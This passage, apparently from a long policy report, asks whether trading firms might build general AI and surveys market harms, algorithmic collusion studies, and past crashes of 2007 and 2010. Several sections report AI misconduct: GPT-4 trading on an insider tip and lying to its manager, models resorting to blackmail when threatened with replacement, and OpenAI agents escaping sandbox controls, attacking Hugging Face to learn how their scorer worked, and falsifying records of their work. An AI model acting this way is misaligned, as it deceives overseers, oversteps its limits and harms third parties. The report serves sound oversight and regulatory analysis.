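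The case provides much less evidence about whether a firm could do this in secret. High-Flyer announced its plans before DeepSeek existed, and DeepSeek published its models' weights and explained its methods. Liang told Yu that the company lost nothing by publishing and that researchers found it rewarding when others built on their work. High-Flyer also managed other people's money, unlike a proprietary trading firm. Still, outsiders learned about DeepSeek's models mainly because Liang chose to tell them. DeepSeek's technical paper on Fire-Flyer 2 came out in 2024, about three years after High-Flyer built the machine.

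DeepSeek has since outgrown its parent's funding. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from the Chinese technology company Tencent. The planned round is larger than the total assets High-Flyer managed in early 2025. A fund of High-Flyer's size could pay for an AI laboratory's first years, but apparently could not fund one of the leading laboratories in 2026.

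### Have other Chinese funds followed?

At least one trading firm has, on a smaller scale. Ubiquant, founded in 2012, managed 80 billion yuan at the end of 2025 and backs IQuest, a research group that has trained its own language models for writing software. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how IQuest trained models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, mainly on code. IQuest reports that the models also do well at general language and mathematics, and it wants them to work as agents.

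These models are almost certainly far below the 10^26 threshold. A 40-billion-parameter model would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach it, roughly 28 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used.

Feng's Cosmic Dawn is a looser parallel. Feng is also a fund manager who started an AI company, but his company makes software for controlling agents, and outside investors have valued it at about 2 billion yuan ($300 million). Ubiquant and Feng, like High-Flyer, have made their AI projects public. A search like this would miss a fund that had secretly trained a general model for its own use, so we can't tell from these examples how common this is.

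### Is trading "AGI-complete"?

Ron Minsky of Jane Street has called trading "AGI-complete", a play on the computer science term "NP-complete". A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are easy to check and a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem with easily checked solutions. By analogy, an AI that fully solved trading would have to be able to solve everything else.

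A trader has to work out what things are worth, and almost anything can affect that. The value of a drug company depends on clinical trials, and the value of wheat on the weather and wars. According to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*, Minsky told Dwarkesh Patel that all the world's problems end up influencing trading. If so, a firm that keeps trying to predict prices better will keep finding reasons to build more general AI.

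That is a good argument that general intelligence would be useful to a trading firm, but not that a firm needs it. To make money, a firm only has to be slightly better than its rivals at pricing a few things. Early in Cho's career at Jane Street, much of the research used spreadsheets and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Many strategies also rely on other people's analysis. When an expert on clinical trials starts buying a drug company's shares, a market maker can raise its price for them without knowing any biology.

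The argument also doesn't show that training on prices would produce general intelligence. A price combines thousands of people's judgments into one number but leaves out their reasons, many of which are written down in the text used to train language models. If Minsky is right, trading firms will probably want models trained on text, images and market data together. Cho named combining such data as one of the group's challenges, and Minsky was excited about using the new reasoning models in more of the trading process.

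### Money, researchers and feedback

Trading firms can pay for long research programmes out of profits. Jane Street made $10.3 billion in profit in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI lost $6.95 billion, according to Blockworks.

But investors have given AI laboratories far more money than the laboratories lose, so they have not had to slow down. A trading firm's owners would also weigh a general model against other uses of the money, including more trading. Most would find it hard to justify spending $5 billion on a model that might match one they could rent.

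Trading firms already employ people who could build such a model. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* (October 2026) cites recruiters who put first-year pay for new machine learning PhDs at $450,000 to $650,000, and sometimes $800,000. Former Google DeepMind scientists have joined Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. Jane Street is hiring people with experience training large language models from scratch, according to songkwwwwwww. Such hiring is better evidence of interest in general AI than owning many GPUs, although a firm might also want those skills to train models on market data.

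Researchers also leave trading firms for AI laboratories. Hudson River Trading has lost several employees to OpenAI, and researchers from the hedge fund Two Sigma have joined Anthropic. The laboratories can offer shares that may rise in value and public recognition, while researchers at a secretive trading firm may never be able to tell anyone what they built. Liang's DeepSeek hired mostly recent graduates, which suggests that a firm can manage without famous recruits, but it also relied on publication to make the work attractive.

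Markets also provide constant feedback. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can score the answer, such as mathematics and programming, and a computer can score every trade by its profit or loss. Jane Street receives tens of terabytes of market data a day. An agent that designs strategies could, in principle, learn continuously from its results without a human scoring them.

That feedback is more useful when the strategy trades often. Let *e* be the average profit per trade divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the profit varies from trade to trade. To be reasonably sure that the profit is not luck, a researcher needs about (2/*e*)² independent trades. A strategy with *e* = 0.01 needs 40,000 trades, which takes four days at 10,000 trades a day. A strategy that trades once a day, with *e* = 0.06, needs about 1,100 trading days, or more than four years, and the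 market may have changed by then.

Trading firms get the quickest feedback from fast strategies, which leave little time for general reasoning. Feedback is slowest for judgments about wars, elections and companies, where general reasoning would help most. A firm can test slow strategies on past data, but an agent that tries thousands of ideas on the same history will find many that worked only by chance. The firm can also spread a slow strategy over thousands of shares to get more results per day, but shares tend to move together, so the results are far from independent.

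### Noise

Cho repeated a colleague's remark that trading researchers have 100 times as much financial data as there is text for language models to learn from, but that 99% of it is garbage and nobody knows which 99%. Part of the reason is that markets are what Minsky calls "anti-inductive". When traders notice a pattern, they trade on it until it disappears, so the remaining data looks more and more random.

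The M3 experiments put numbers on one part of this. Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next order:

loss = 5.37 + 1.60/N^0.38 + 1.00/D^0.31

Here N is the number of parameters in millions and D is the number of training tokens in billions. With 100 million parameters and 32 billion tokens, the loss is about 5.99. If the formula holds for larger models, making the model ten times larger would lower the loss by less than 3%. Even an infinitely large model with infinite data could lower it by only about 10%, because 5.37 is a constant term in the formula.

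Model size mattered even less in the artificial markets of *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026), where models with only about 100,000 parameters reached the lowest possible loss. Real markets are more complicated, so a real trading model would probably gain more from size. Still, if a small model can learn most of what the data contains, there is little reason to expect a large one to develop surprising new abilities.

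There are two replies. First, a tiny improvement in prediction can be worth billions of dollars, so firms may keep building bigger models even when the gains are small. Second, language models have a similar floor, and they have acquired striking new abilities as their loss fell by small amounts. But language models have to learn different things to get closer to that floor. Predicting the next word of a proof or a court judgment can require following the argument, while predicting the next order in one share mostly requires knowledge of recent orders. Noise therefore makes general AI unlikely to emerge from order data alone, but a trading firm could still train on text.

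### Speed against prediction

Some of Jane Street's strategies require it to respond to a message from the exchange in under 100 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel 30 metres. Ordinary computers are too slow, so the firm uses chips called FPGAs, which engineers can configure for a single task and connect directly to the network cable. The chip can start sending its response before the incoming message has finished arriving. Only a very simple model can run that quickly. An advanced language model might take a million times as long, according to Blockworks.

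An accurate forecast can be worthless if it arrives too late. Suppose a large model correctly predicts that a share will rise steadily by 3 cents over the next minute, but takes 40 seconds to do so. By then the share has already risen 2 cents, and the cost of trading may use up the third. A cruder model that captures only half of the rise but produces its forecast in a millisecond would make more money. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading described language models as "good at predicting one minute out, but not fast enough to monetize it". Much of Khoury's job is to find the best compromises between speed and accuracy, which are the models that could become more accurate only by becoming slower.

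This pushes firms towards small, specialised models that suit their hardware. Cho explained that researchers at Jane Street increasingly start with the hardware's limits and then look for the best model that fits within them.

But speed constrains only part of the business. Jane Street combines fast strategies with others that allow hours or even a day for a decision, and it can use large models for the slower ones. Research has no such deadline, so a slow general agent can spend a week designing a tiny model that trades in nanoseconds. The agent would decide how the firm trades without sending any orders itself. Someone who inspected only the trading system would find a simple program and might miss the more capable AI that designed it.

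### Would a firm build what it can buy?

Jane Street prefers specialised models with narrow objectives, such as estimating what a share is worth. Minsky's description of these models is hard to reconcile with Blockworks's claim that the firm's data centres exist "exclusively to train new LLMs" (large language models).

A firm's current objectives are weak evidence about its future ones. High-Flyer spent years on trading before it announced an interest in AGI. Outsiders could not have predicted DeepSeek from the fund's trading models, and the same chips can be used for trading or AGI research.

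Cost is a more serious obstacle. A firm that wants a general model can rent one from an AI laboratory for a tiny fraction of what it would cost to train. Minsky said in the Signals and Threads episode that Jane Street produces its own models for trading but often builds assistants on what outside vendors offer.

If a trading firm rents a model, its rivals can rent the same one, so the model alone gives it no advantage. The firm may also have to trust another company with some of its most valuable secrets. It can avoid sharing those secrets by running an open-weight model itself, and it can gain an advantage by training that model further on its own data. Both cost much less than training a model from scratch. As long as good open-weight models are available, an ordinary trading firm has little commercial reason to train its own general model. That would change if developers stopped publishing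 their weights, or if open models fell so far behind the best ones that firms lost money by using them.

High-Flyer's decision to fund DeepSeek did not depend on commercial reasons. Liang told Yu that there was probably no commercial case for DeepSeek's research, and compared the fund's cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play it. The owners of a proprietary trading firm could fund similar research for similar reasons, and they would have no outside investors to object.

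## What harm could such a system do?

A specialised trading system could damage markets even if it contained no information about the world outside them. A general model could do other kinds of harm too, such as helping a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Researchers can use simulations to test some of the worries about markets.

### Brittle markets and traders that profit from panic

In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England committee that looks out for threats to the financial system, imagined two "deep trading agents" named Val and Flo. Both are neural networks that choose and carry out their own trading strategies.

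Val estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs from its estimate. If Val does this better than people, money will flow to Val and systems like it, and human traders will leave the market. Prices will become more accurate in calm times. But if firms settle on the same best design and train it on the same data, their systems may all sell at once, with few traders left who disagree and are willing to buy.

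Neural networks can also change their answers abruptly when their inputs barely change. Hall's example was an image classifier that recognised a panda, then confidently called it a gibbon after researchers altered the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A tiny change in prices might likewise turn a trading model's "buy" into a "strong sell". A human supervisor would struggle to tell whether the model had made a mistake or had found something real in the data.

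Flo predicts what other traders will do. It might learn that it earns the most during a panic, and that its own selling makes a panic worse. Worsening a panic could then serve its designers' goal of profit but harm the public, which needs a stable market. A firm could watch Flo through months of ordinary trading and see nothing wrong until a shock arrived. Human traders have the same incentive, and rules against market abuse restrain them. Hall suggested training such rules into the model, but a firm would then have to check that the model had learned to comply and not just to avoid getting caught.

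Hall called all this a thought experiment and saw neither danger in the markets of 2024. A survey by the Dutch regulator had already found that proprietary traders mostly used simple statistical methods. That no longer describes the largest firms well, since neural networks now drive Jane Street's trading. The evidence for brittleness still comes mostly from analogies to image classifiers and to past crashes in which fast trading programs triggered one another's selling.

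Hall also acknowledged that AI traders might be as varied as human ones, at least at first. Secrecy between firms helps maintain that variety, because firms that hide their models are less likely to build the same one. Some of it would be lost if firms built agents on the same few bought or downloaded models.

### Why two traders might hold back

Trading programs might also learn to collude. Traders who share a piece of information can do this by trading less, much as shops do it by keeping prices high. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and that every unit either of them buys raises the price by $1. If each buys 4 units, the price rises by $8, and each trader makes $4 on every unit, or $16 in all. If each buys only 3, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18. But a trader who buys 4 while the other buys 3 makes $20 and leaves the other with $15, so if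 they meet only once, both will buy 4.

If they meet repeatedly, fear of retaliation can keep them at 3. To see when, take a game with a stronger temptation. Each trader earns 10 per round while both show restraint. A trader who defects earns 15 once. The other then competes hard for ever after, which leaves each of them with 6 per round. Let δ be the weight a trader gives to profit in the next round compared with profit now:

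restraint: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

defection: 15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that restraint is worth at least as much as defection when 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, or δ ≥ 5/9. At δ = 0.5, defection is worth 21 and restraint 20. At δ = 0.95, defection is worth 129 and restraint 200. When rounds are a fraction of a second apart, a trader has little reason to discount the next one, so δ is close to 1.

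The threat works only if the other trader notices the defection. If noticing takes one extra round, the defector earns 15 twice, and δ must be at least √(5/9), or about 0.75. If other people's random orders hide the defection completely, there is no threat. The calculation does not require the traders to communicate.

### Programs that learned to collude

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at such restraint by themselves. In each round of their simulated market, two programs receive the true value of an asset. Noise traders buy and sell at random, while price-driven investors, such as amateurs who follow charts, respond only to the price. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders, but not who sent them.

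The programs use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation. After a trade it updates one score:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The program usually picks the order with the highest score. Sometimes it picks one at random, but less and less often as time goes on. It keeps a table with a score for each order size in each situation, and a situation consists of the last price, the last value and the current value. With 31 possible prices, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries, none of which records that the program has a rival.

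The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and let every run continue until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. They measured profits on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). With little random trading and many price-driven investors, the average was about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10% more than they would have under competition. Even a perfect cartel earns only about an eighth more in a market like this, as with the $18 and $16 above, so the programs made most of the extra profit available.

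In that market, each program could infer from the last price whether the other had held back. The programs learned to trade gently after a modest price move and aggressively after a large one. When the researchers forced one program to trade more heavily for a single round, it earned more at its rival's expense. In the next round both programs traded aggressively, and both earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, their extra profit fell to zero, which is good evidence that the threat of punishment had sustained it.

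With heavy random trading, the price revealed too little for that. The programs still ended up trading cautiously because of a flaw in how they learn. A large order loses a lot of money when random orders happen to push the price the wrong way. The program then gives that order a low score and stops trying it, so the score is never corrected. After a lucky win, it repeats the order, and further results correct the score. Over time, the programs drop aggressive orders that would have been profitable. When the researchers forced one program to trade more heavily in this market, the other did not react.

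Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, so an order of a given size moved the price further. The researchers warn that if a regulator limited the programs' memory to prevent punishment, the learning flaw could get worse.

These markets are much simpler than real ones. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. A real market would often change before then, although firms can train programs in simulators. Collusion generally weakened as the researchers increased the number of programs from two to nine. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues noted that all the programs used the same algorithm with the same settings, which helped them collude but was not essential. They suggested that firms relying on similar foundation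 models could also end up alike.

A later experiment casts doubt on whether all of this is collusion. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argued that a cartel exists only if its members punish those who cheat. They copied a running market, made one trader cheat in the copy and compared the two versions. Their Q-learning traders had gone 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, yet the rival ignored the cheating, and cheating was profitable. With less random trading, the rival reacted weakly, but cheating was still profitable. This fits the learning flaw that Dou and colleagues described. However, the punishment mechanism depends on price-driven investors, and the market Tran and Yu describe has none. Punishment therefore remains plausible in the markets where Dou and colleagues found it.

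### A cartel with no agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Investigators look for messages, meetings and other signs that competitors agreed. Two Q-learning programs that collude without an agreement leave no such evidence. Dou and colleagues conclude that current law largely fails to cover this kind of collusion.

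Some critics would say that the law is right not to cover it. "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" asked Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*. That is a fair objection to the word "collusion", but the investors on the other side of the trades lose the same amount of money whether or not the word applies.

Laws that depend on intent have a similar problem. The SEC's Rule 10b-5, which it uses against insider trading and some market manipulation, prohibits schemes to defraud, and American courts require proof that the defendant meant to deceive or was reckless. A firm may have told its system only to make money. If employees noticed that the system was manipulating prices and left it running, a prosecutor would have a strong case. The case would be weaker if nobody had checked, which gives the firm a reason not to check. Hall had in mind a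 stricter standard for Britain, where managers answer for what their algorithms do. On that view, a manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one is responsible for whatever goes wrong as a result.

Even a regulator with clear authority would find it hard to prove collusion from trading records alone. Cautious trading looks much the same whether the programs are punishing each other, have learned badly or are simply careful. The test that Tran and Yu used can distinguish these cases, but it requires a working copy of the programs and permission to experiment on them. The remedy would also be unusual, because a court would have to order firms to retrain a model to trade more aggressively instead of ordering them to cancel an agreement.

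### Language models as traders

A language model can also break rules that it can state. In the best-known demonstration, in 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a trader at an invented company. *Artificial Insider*, Manabat's legal study of the risk to financial firms, describes the set-up. A manager emailed the model to demand better results, the model looked for good trades and found none, and a colleague predicted a bad quarter. Another employee then passed on a tip about something like an unannounced merger and warned that trading on it was not allowed.

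In some runs GPT-4 made the trade, usually after acknowledging in its private reasoning that the trade was illegal. It then hid the real reason from its manager, and sometimes repeated the lie when questioned. The experimenters could catch this easily because they had planted the tip. A compliance officer at a real firm would not know which of thousands of trades to check.

GPT-4 is several generations old, but researchers have seen related behaviour in newer models. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. According to Manabat, most often resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, and many leaked secrets to a competitor at least sometimes. Anthropic had deliberately made the harmful act look like the only way for the model to protect its goal. Manabat knew of no real case in which a misaligned AI system had committed insider trading.

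Studies of collusion among language models have had mixed results. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes a simulated metals market in which language models were the buyers and sellers. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another. Oversight by a regulator reduced the collusion, while pressure to make more profit made it earlier and stronger. Unlike the Q-learning programs, language models that collude by message leave text that an investigator can read.

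When they could not message each other, newer models have done little to enforce a cartel. Tran and Yu tested 13 language models without extra training, and GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as it would under full competition. In a separate pricing game, only one of nine models punished a rival that cut its price. Most of the models that wrote about starting a price war never started one, so a supervisor who relied on their notes would have been misled.

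When Tran and Yu gave a small language model extra training against a rival that kept undercutting its prices, the model learned to match the cuts. In four of nine training runs, two copies of the resulting model could keep prices high and make a 10% price cut unprofitable. A trading firm that further trains a bought or downloaded model on its own profits could therefore produce collusion that no test of the original model would have revealed.

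### Harm outside markets

The harms outside finance come mainly from general models. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to do damage, such as by attacking a power company's computers or designing a weapon. California and New York wrote their AI laws largely with such disasters in mind. A trading firm that keeps its model to itself has to worry about misuse by its employees and by thieves who copy the model's weights. Far fewer people could misuse this model than a chatbot with millions of users, but the firm also has less reason than a chatbot company to test its model for dangerous abilities or train it to refuse harmful requests.

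Another harm is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. For years the evidence came mostly from staged tests like Apollo's, but in July 2026 a real case occurred at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident that occurred while the company was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents running on these models got around the controls that should have cut them off from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to do this. An internal model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of the damage. The agents had very large budgets for reasoning, and many were working on tasks that may have been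 impossible. OpenAI was also running them with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they assumed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

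A trading firm could create the same incentive by scoring a research agent on the simulated profit of the strategies it invents. If the agent can alter the simulator or find data it should not have, it may reach a high score more easily that way than by inventing a good strategy. Most such cheating would only waste the firm's money, but it would become dangerous to others if the agent searched for such data on an exchange's or a rival's computers.

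### Who noticed, and who could report it?

OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm on 19 July. The company found evidence that its agents were responsible on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

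OpenAI says an agent left the first unauthorised message for other agents on 12 May, almost ten weeks before the company understood what was happening. One internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its importance. The victim announced the break-in before OpenAI raised its own alarm. If a trading firm's agents broke only into the firm's own systems, there would be no outside victim to announce it.

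Three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. They read the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

Wijk and colleagues had limited independence. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that, while editing, they had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They stood by their conclusions and wrote that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed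 nothing important to them.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of it to AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of what they had done. Financial supervision relies heavily on firms' own logs, which are weaker evidence if the systems they describe can edit them.

Even so, people who had seen the raw material published a second account of the incident. OpenAI had invited them in, and a trading firm could do the same, but no comparable report on a trading firm's agents appears to be public.

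The incident shows that a developer can lose control of its agents for days without realising it. Trading firms' agents might not behave this way, since this model had unusual abilities and its training had rewarded some forms of cheating. But OpenAI expects many other models to become similarly capable soon, including open ones that a trading firm could download. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson also expects attackers to use groups of agents like these on purpose.

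OpenAI regained control by stopping the test runs and locking away the internal model's weights. No developer is known to have permanently lost control of an AI system, so permanent loss of control remains a prediction.

### Which harms require general AI?

The table lists general capability and autonomy separately.

| Harm | Needs general capability? | Needs autonomy? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
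| Many systems selling at once | No | Yes | Past crashes; analogy with image classifiers |
| Making a panic worse for profit | No | Yes | Thought experiment |
| Collusion without messages | No | Yes | Simulations with a few traders |
| Insider trading and lying about it | Some, to understand a tip and write a false report | Yes | Staged tests |
| Deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack | Yes | No, though it helps | Skills shown at an AI laboratory; no known case at a trading firm |
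| Temporary loss of control of agents | Yes, if they are to break into other systems | Yes | A real incident at an AI laboratory |
| Permanent loss of control | Yes | Yes | No known case |

Training compute is a poor guide to harms that don't require general capability. The colluding programs that Dou and colleagues studied were tables of 46,500 numbers, and a full experiment of 1,000 runs took at most six hours on 400 ordinary processor cores. A rule that applies only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations would never cover these programs, and it could also miss a dangerous agent that a firm had built on a downloaded model.

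Trading records might show a supervisor that several firms' systems were selling together, but they wouldn't show that a general model had helped an employee attack a power company. To find that out, someone would have to test the model or watch how people inside the firm used it.

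## How were malfunctions of trading algorithms discovered and explained?

Three failures of automated trading between 2007 and 2012 are documented well enough to show who noticed them first and how long it took to explain them. Only one, at the American broker Knight Capital, began with an ordinary software error. In the other two, most of the programs worked as intended, and the damage came from their effects on one another.

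### August 2007: the quantitative funds' bad week

In 2007 many quantitative hedge funds used models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short. Selling a share short means borrowing it and selling it, hoping to buy it back later for less. A fund with equal amounts bought and sold short is called market-neutral, because if the whole market falls, it gains about as much on the shares it sold short as it loses on the shares it bought.

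In the week of 6 August, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds lost heavily. The following week, the press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such day would be unlikely in the whole history of the universe, so the funds had badly underestimated their risks.

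Outsiders could see little of this at first. The S&P 500 share index rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, the first two days of heavy losses. The news came out partly because funds told their investors. For example, the Wall Street Journal reported on 10 August that Renaissance Technologies had told its investors that a key fund was down 8.7% for the month. A proprietary trading firm with the same losses would have had no outside investors to tell.

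Two MIT researchers, Khandani and Lo (2007), offered an early explanation in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* They finished a first draft on 20 September, six weeks after the worst losses. They had no access to the funds' trades or the records of the banks that lent to the funds, but they knew the business because Lo was also chief scientific officer of the investment firm AlphaSimplex.

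Khandani and Lo took a simple trading strategy from the academic literature and calculated what it would have earned each day. The strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better:

position in a share = −(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday) / number of shares

Suppose share A rose 3% yesterday, B did not move and C fell 3%. The strategy sells short $100 of A, buys $100 of C and ignores B. If both moves partly reverse today, with A falling 1% and C rising 1%, the strategy makes $2. If A rises another 1% and C falls another 1%, it loses $2.

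Prices often reverse a little, so the strategy usually makes money. It loses when yesterday's moves continue, which can happen when a large fund spends days selling what it owns and buying back what it has sold short. Heavy losses on the simulated strategy are therefore a sign that somebody may be closing a large portfolio in a hurry.

The researchers ran the strategy on about 3,600 American shares. They had to guess how much the real funds had borrowed. The strategy's average daily return had dropped from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, and a fund would have needed leverage of about 8 to 1 to keep its returns at the old level. With that leverage, $25 of a fund's own money supports $100 of shares bought and $100 sold short, so a $2 loss is 8% of that money.

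| Day in August 2007 | Simulated strategy | With 8 to 1 leverage | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

With leverage, the strategy lost more than a quarter of its money in three days and recovered most of it on the fourth. Khandani and Lo inferred that one or more large market-neutral portfolios had been sold off very quickly, probably because a lender demanded money or the owner needed cash after losing money on mortgages. Funds with similar holdings then lost money and cut their own positions, which pushed prices further in the same direction. Funds that sold on Wednesday or Thursday missed much of Friday's recovery.

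Several details support this account. The index did not fall on Tuesday and Wednesday, as it would have in a general sale of shares. The price changes reversed on Friday, which would not have happened if the shares' worth had changed lastingly. Losses were also worst in the shares of medium-sized companies. Such funds had most reason to trade these, because the largest companies' shares offered the strategy little profit and the smallest companies' shares were hard to trade in bulk.

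On this account, the funds could have lost money even if none of their trading models was faulty. Khandani and Lo imagined that many funds had bought every share with an odd identification number and sold short every share with an even one. If one large fund closed its positions quickly, all the others would lose money, whatever the merits of the strategy. The funds' risk models had not accounted for how many other funds held the same shares.

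The evidence was indirect, and the simulation ignored trading costs. In a follow-up with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual transactions and corrected the timing. They found signs of a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of Monday 6 August, when the first simulation had shown a profit. Daily prices had not revealed the start of the trouble. Simulations of five other common strategies suggested that the unwinding of such portfolios had begun in July.

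They never established whose portfolio it was, or whether the owner had been forced to sell. They wrote in 2007 that some people in the industry already knew what had happened but were not free to disclose it.

### 6 May 2010: the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in about half an hour. In a joint report dated September 2010, the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC traced the collapse to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. They blamed a program that a mutual fund company had used to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned.

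The program started at 2:32 p.m. and aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the report's description quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

Under that rule, heavy trading counts as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass those contracts back and forth and raise volume to 30,000 a minute, the program sells 2,700, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived.

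Buyers were disappearing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official about the inquiry, reported that the number of contracts traders were offering to buy, across all prices, fell from about 100,000 in the morning to below 50,000 by mid-afternoon. It was 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later. The price dropped 5% in five minutes. The exchange's computer then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

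The trouble had already spread to ordinary shares. Many trading firms cut back or stopped trading because their systems had hit limits on losses or positions, and staff could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble fell as much as 36%. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

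Anyone watching prices could see that something was wrong, but finding out why took almost five months. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out twelve days after the crash, and Berman said it contained no real explanations. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so the CFTC assembled its data in a few weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges, which kept their records in different formats, so an SEC team needed three months to combine them. Even then, the team analyzed them mostly at one-minute intervals, although many firms traded in milliseconds.

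Other SEC staff interviewed trading firms, up to four a day. The staff had expected to hear about trading halts and problems sending orders between exchanges. Most firms said these had mattered little and that they had pulled back because they did not trust what they saw. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) announced the final report on 1 October.

### Why full records did not settle the argument

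Critics soon objected to the report's emphasis on one seller. CME, which runs the exchange, said the seller's orders made up less than 9% of E-mini trading while the program ran. The timing also looked odd, because the program sold only about 35,000 contracts before the price turned and sold the rest as the price recovered.

Berman replied that the investigators had never thought each sale moved the price directly. They thought the order changed what other traders did, and that the effect took a few minutes to spread. An investigator has to know which account made each trade to see this. The CFTC had this information, but the public data feed leaves out traders' identities.

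The market data company Nanex wrongly argued that the seller had only waited for buyers to come to it and had never sent orders designed to trade immediately. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, a later study of the seller's trades found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

Better records could not show whether the crash would have happened without the order. More than half of the morning's buying interest had disappeared before the order could have had much effect, so analysts may reasonably disagree about whether to blame the large order or the weak market it hit. Researchers can simulate the market without the order, but they cannot check the result against what would really have happened on 6 May.

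Kirilenko and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether the fastest traders had behaved differently during the crash. They had account-level records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They used the earlier days to identify accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and called the most active of these High Frequency Traders. They then compared, second by second, how these accounts' holdings changed as prices moved.

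The holdings of the fastest programs responded to prices in the same way during the crash as before it, while those of slower market makers responded differently that day. Together, the two groups never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. So the fastest programs do not seem to have malfunctioned. They traded as usual, but absorbing the sale would have required someone to take a much larger risk.

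The paper is careful, but it is not an independent check on the regulators. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, part of the joint report's account came from an early version of the paper, and the CFTC reviewed how the researchers presented the confidential data.

### An arrest five years later

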